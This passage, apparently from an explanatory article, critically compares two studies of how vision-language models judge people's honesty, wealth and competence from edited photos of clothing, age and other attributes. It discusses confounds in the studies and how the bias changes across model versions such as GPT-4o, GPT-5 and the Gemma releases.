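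The clothing pictures showed the whole body, while the original pictures and all the other edits showed only the head and shoulders. The measured effect of a suit therefore includes the effect of showing the face from farther away. Kolli and colleagues ask readers to bear this in mind, but it may also undermine their finding that age amplifies the effect of clothes. Smart casual clothing raised the share of favourable answers by 0.08 for young people and 0.17 for elderly people. But the elderly gained more from every style, and for eight of the nine the difference was between 0.065 and 0.091, whether the clothes were formal, sporty or streetwear. A simpler explanation for this consistent gap is that wrinkles are harder to see in a full-body picture.

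Comparing full-body pictures with each other avoids this problem. Relative to casual clothes, formal evening wear raised the share by about 0.07 and worn-out clothes lowered it by about 0.22. The large effect of worn-out clothes supports the paper's claim that unfavourable cues have more influence than favourable ones. A full-body picture of each person in plain clothes would have been an even better baseline.

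The shifts also depended on the question. Averaged over all the edits, the share of favourable answers rose by 0.24 for stylish or unstylish and by 0.11 for wealthy or poor, but hardly changed for honesty, loyalty and trustworthiness. Lehr and colleagues, by contrast, found strong trustworthiness judgements in GPT-4o, but their model and test were both different. They changed the shape and texture of the face, which Kolli and colleagues mostly left alone, and asked for a choice between two faces. In *StylisticBias* the models judged one picture at a time, and about two thirds of the edits left the answers to a given question practically unchanged. If a model calls a man honest in all 12 answers both before and after an edit, the shift is zero, even if the edit made the answer slightly less certain.

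The researchers also compared the unedited faces by group. The standard deviation between groups in the average share of favourable answers was 0.075 for age, 0.069 for body type, 0.038 for ethnicity and 0.030 for gender. Elderly and obese people got less favourable answers. These comparisons involve different faces, so they are less controlled than the single edits.

Each edited picture changed only one attribute, so the study can't show whether some attributes matter only in combination, such as glasses that raise a competence judgement only when worn with a suit. Testing every pair of edits from different categories would take roughly 500 more versions of each face, or fewer for some, because men in the set wore no make-up and women had no beards. The edits may also have changed more than the intended attribute. The researchers inspected 90 per cent of the pictures and judged 98 per cent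 of those acceptable, but a faint smile is easy to overlook, and expression had a large effect on CLIP.

### Older and newer models

Lehr and colleagues suggest that bias may grow as models become more capable. In hiring and investment decisions, the newer models GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all chose the competent-looking face more often than GPT-4o did. In simple judgements of competence, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview chose that face clearly more often than GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it about as often as GPT-4o.

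Google's open Gemma models changed in the opposite direction. Kolli and colleagues found that an edit moved the share of favourable answers by at least 0.25 in 30 per cent of cases for Gemma 3 and 13 per cent for Gemma 4. The two models' average shifts across the 25 questions had a correlation of 0.75, so the edits tended to affect both models on the same questions, but they affected Gemma 4 less. They also report that larger models show smaller effects, which does not fit this comparison, because the Gemma 4 version they tested uses about 4 billion parameters at a time and their Gemma 3 has 12 billion.

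The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different tasks, and neither establishes a general trend. GPT-4o and GPT-5 behaved so differently on the same faces that results for one version are a poor guide to the next. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models than GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5.
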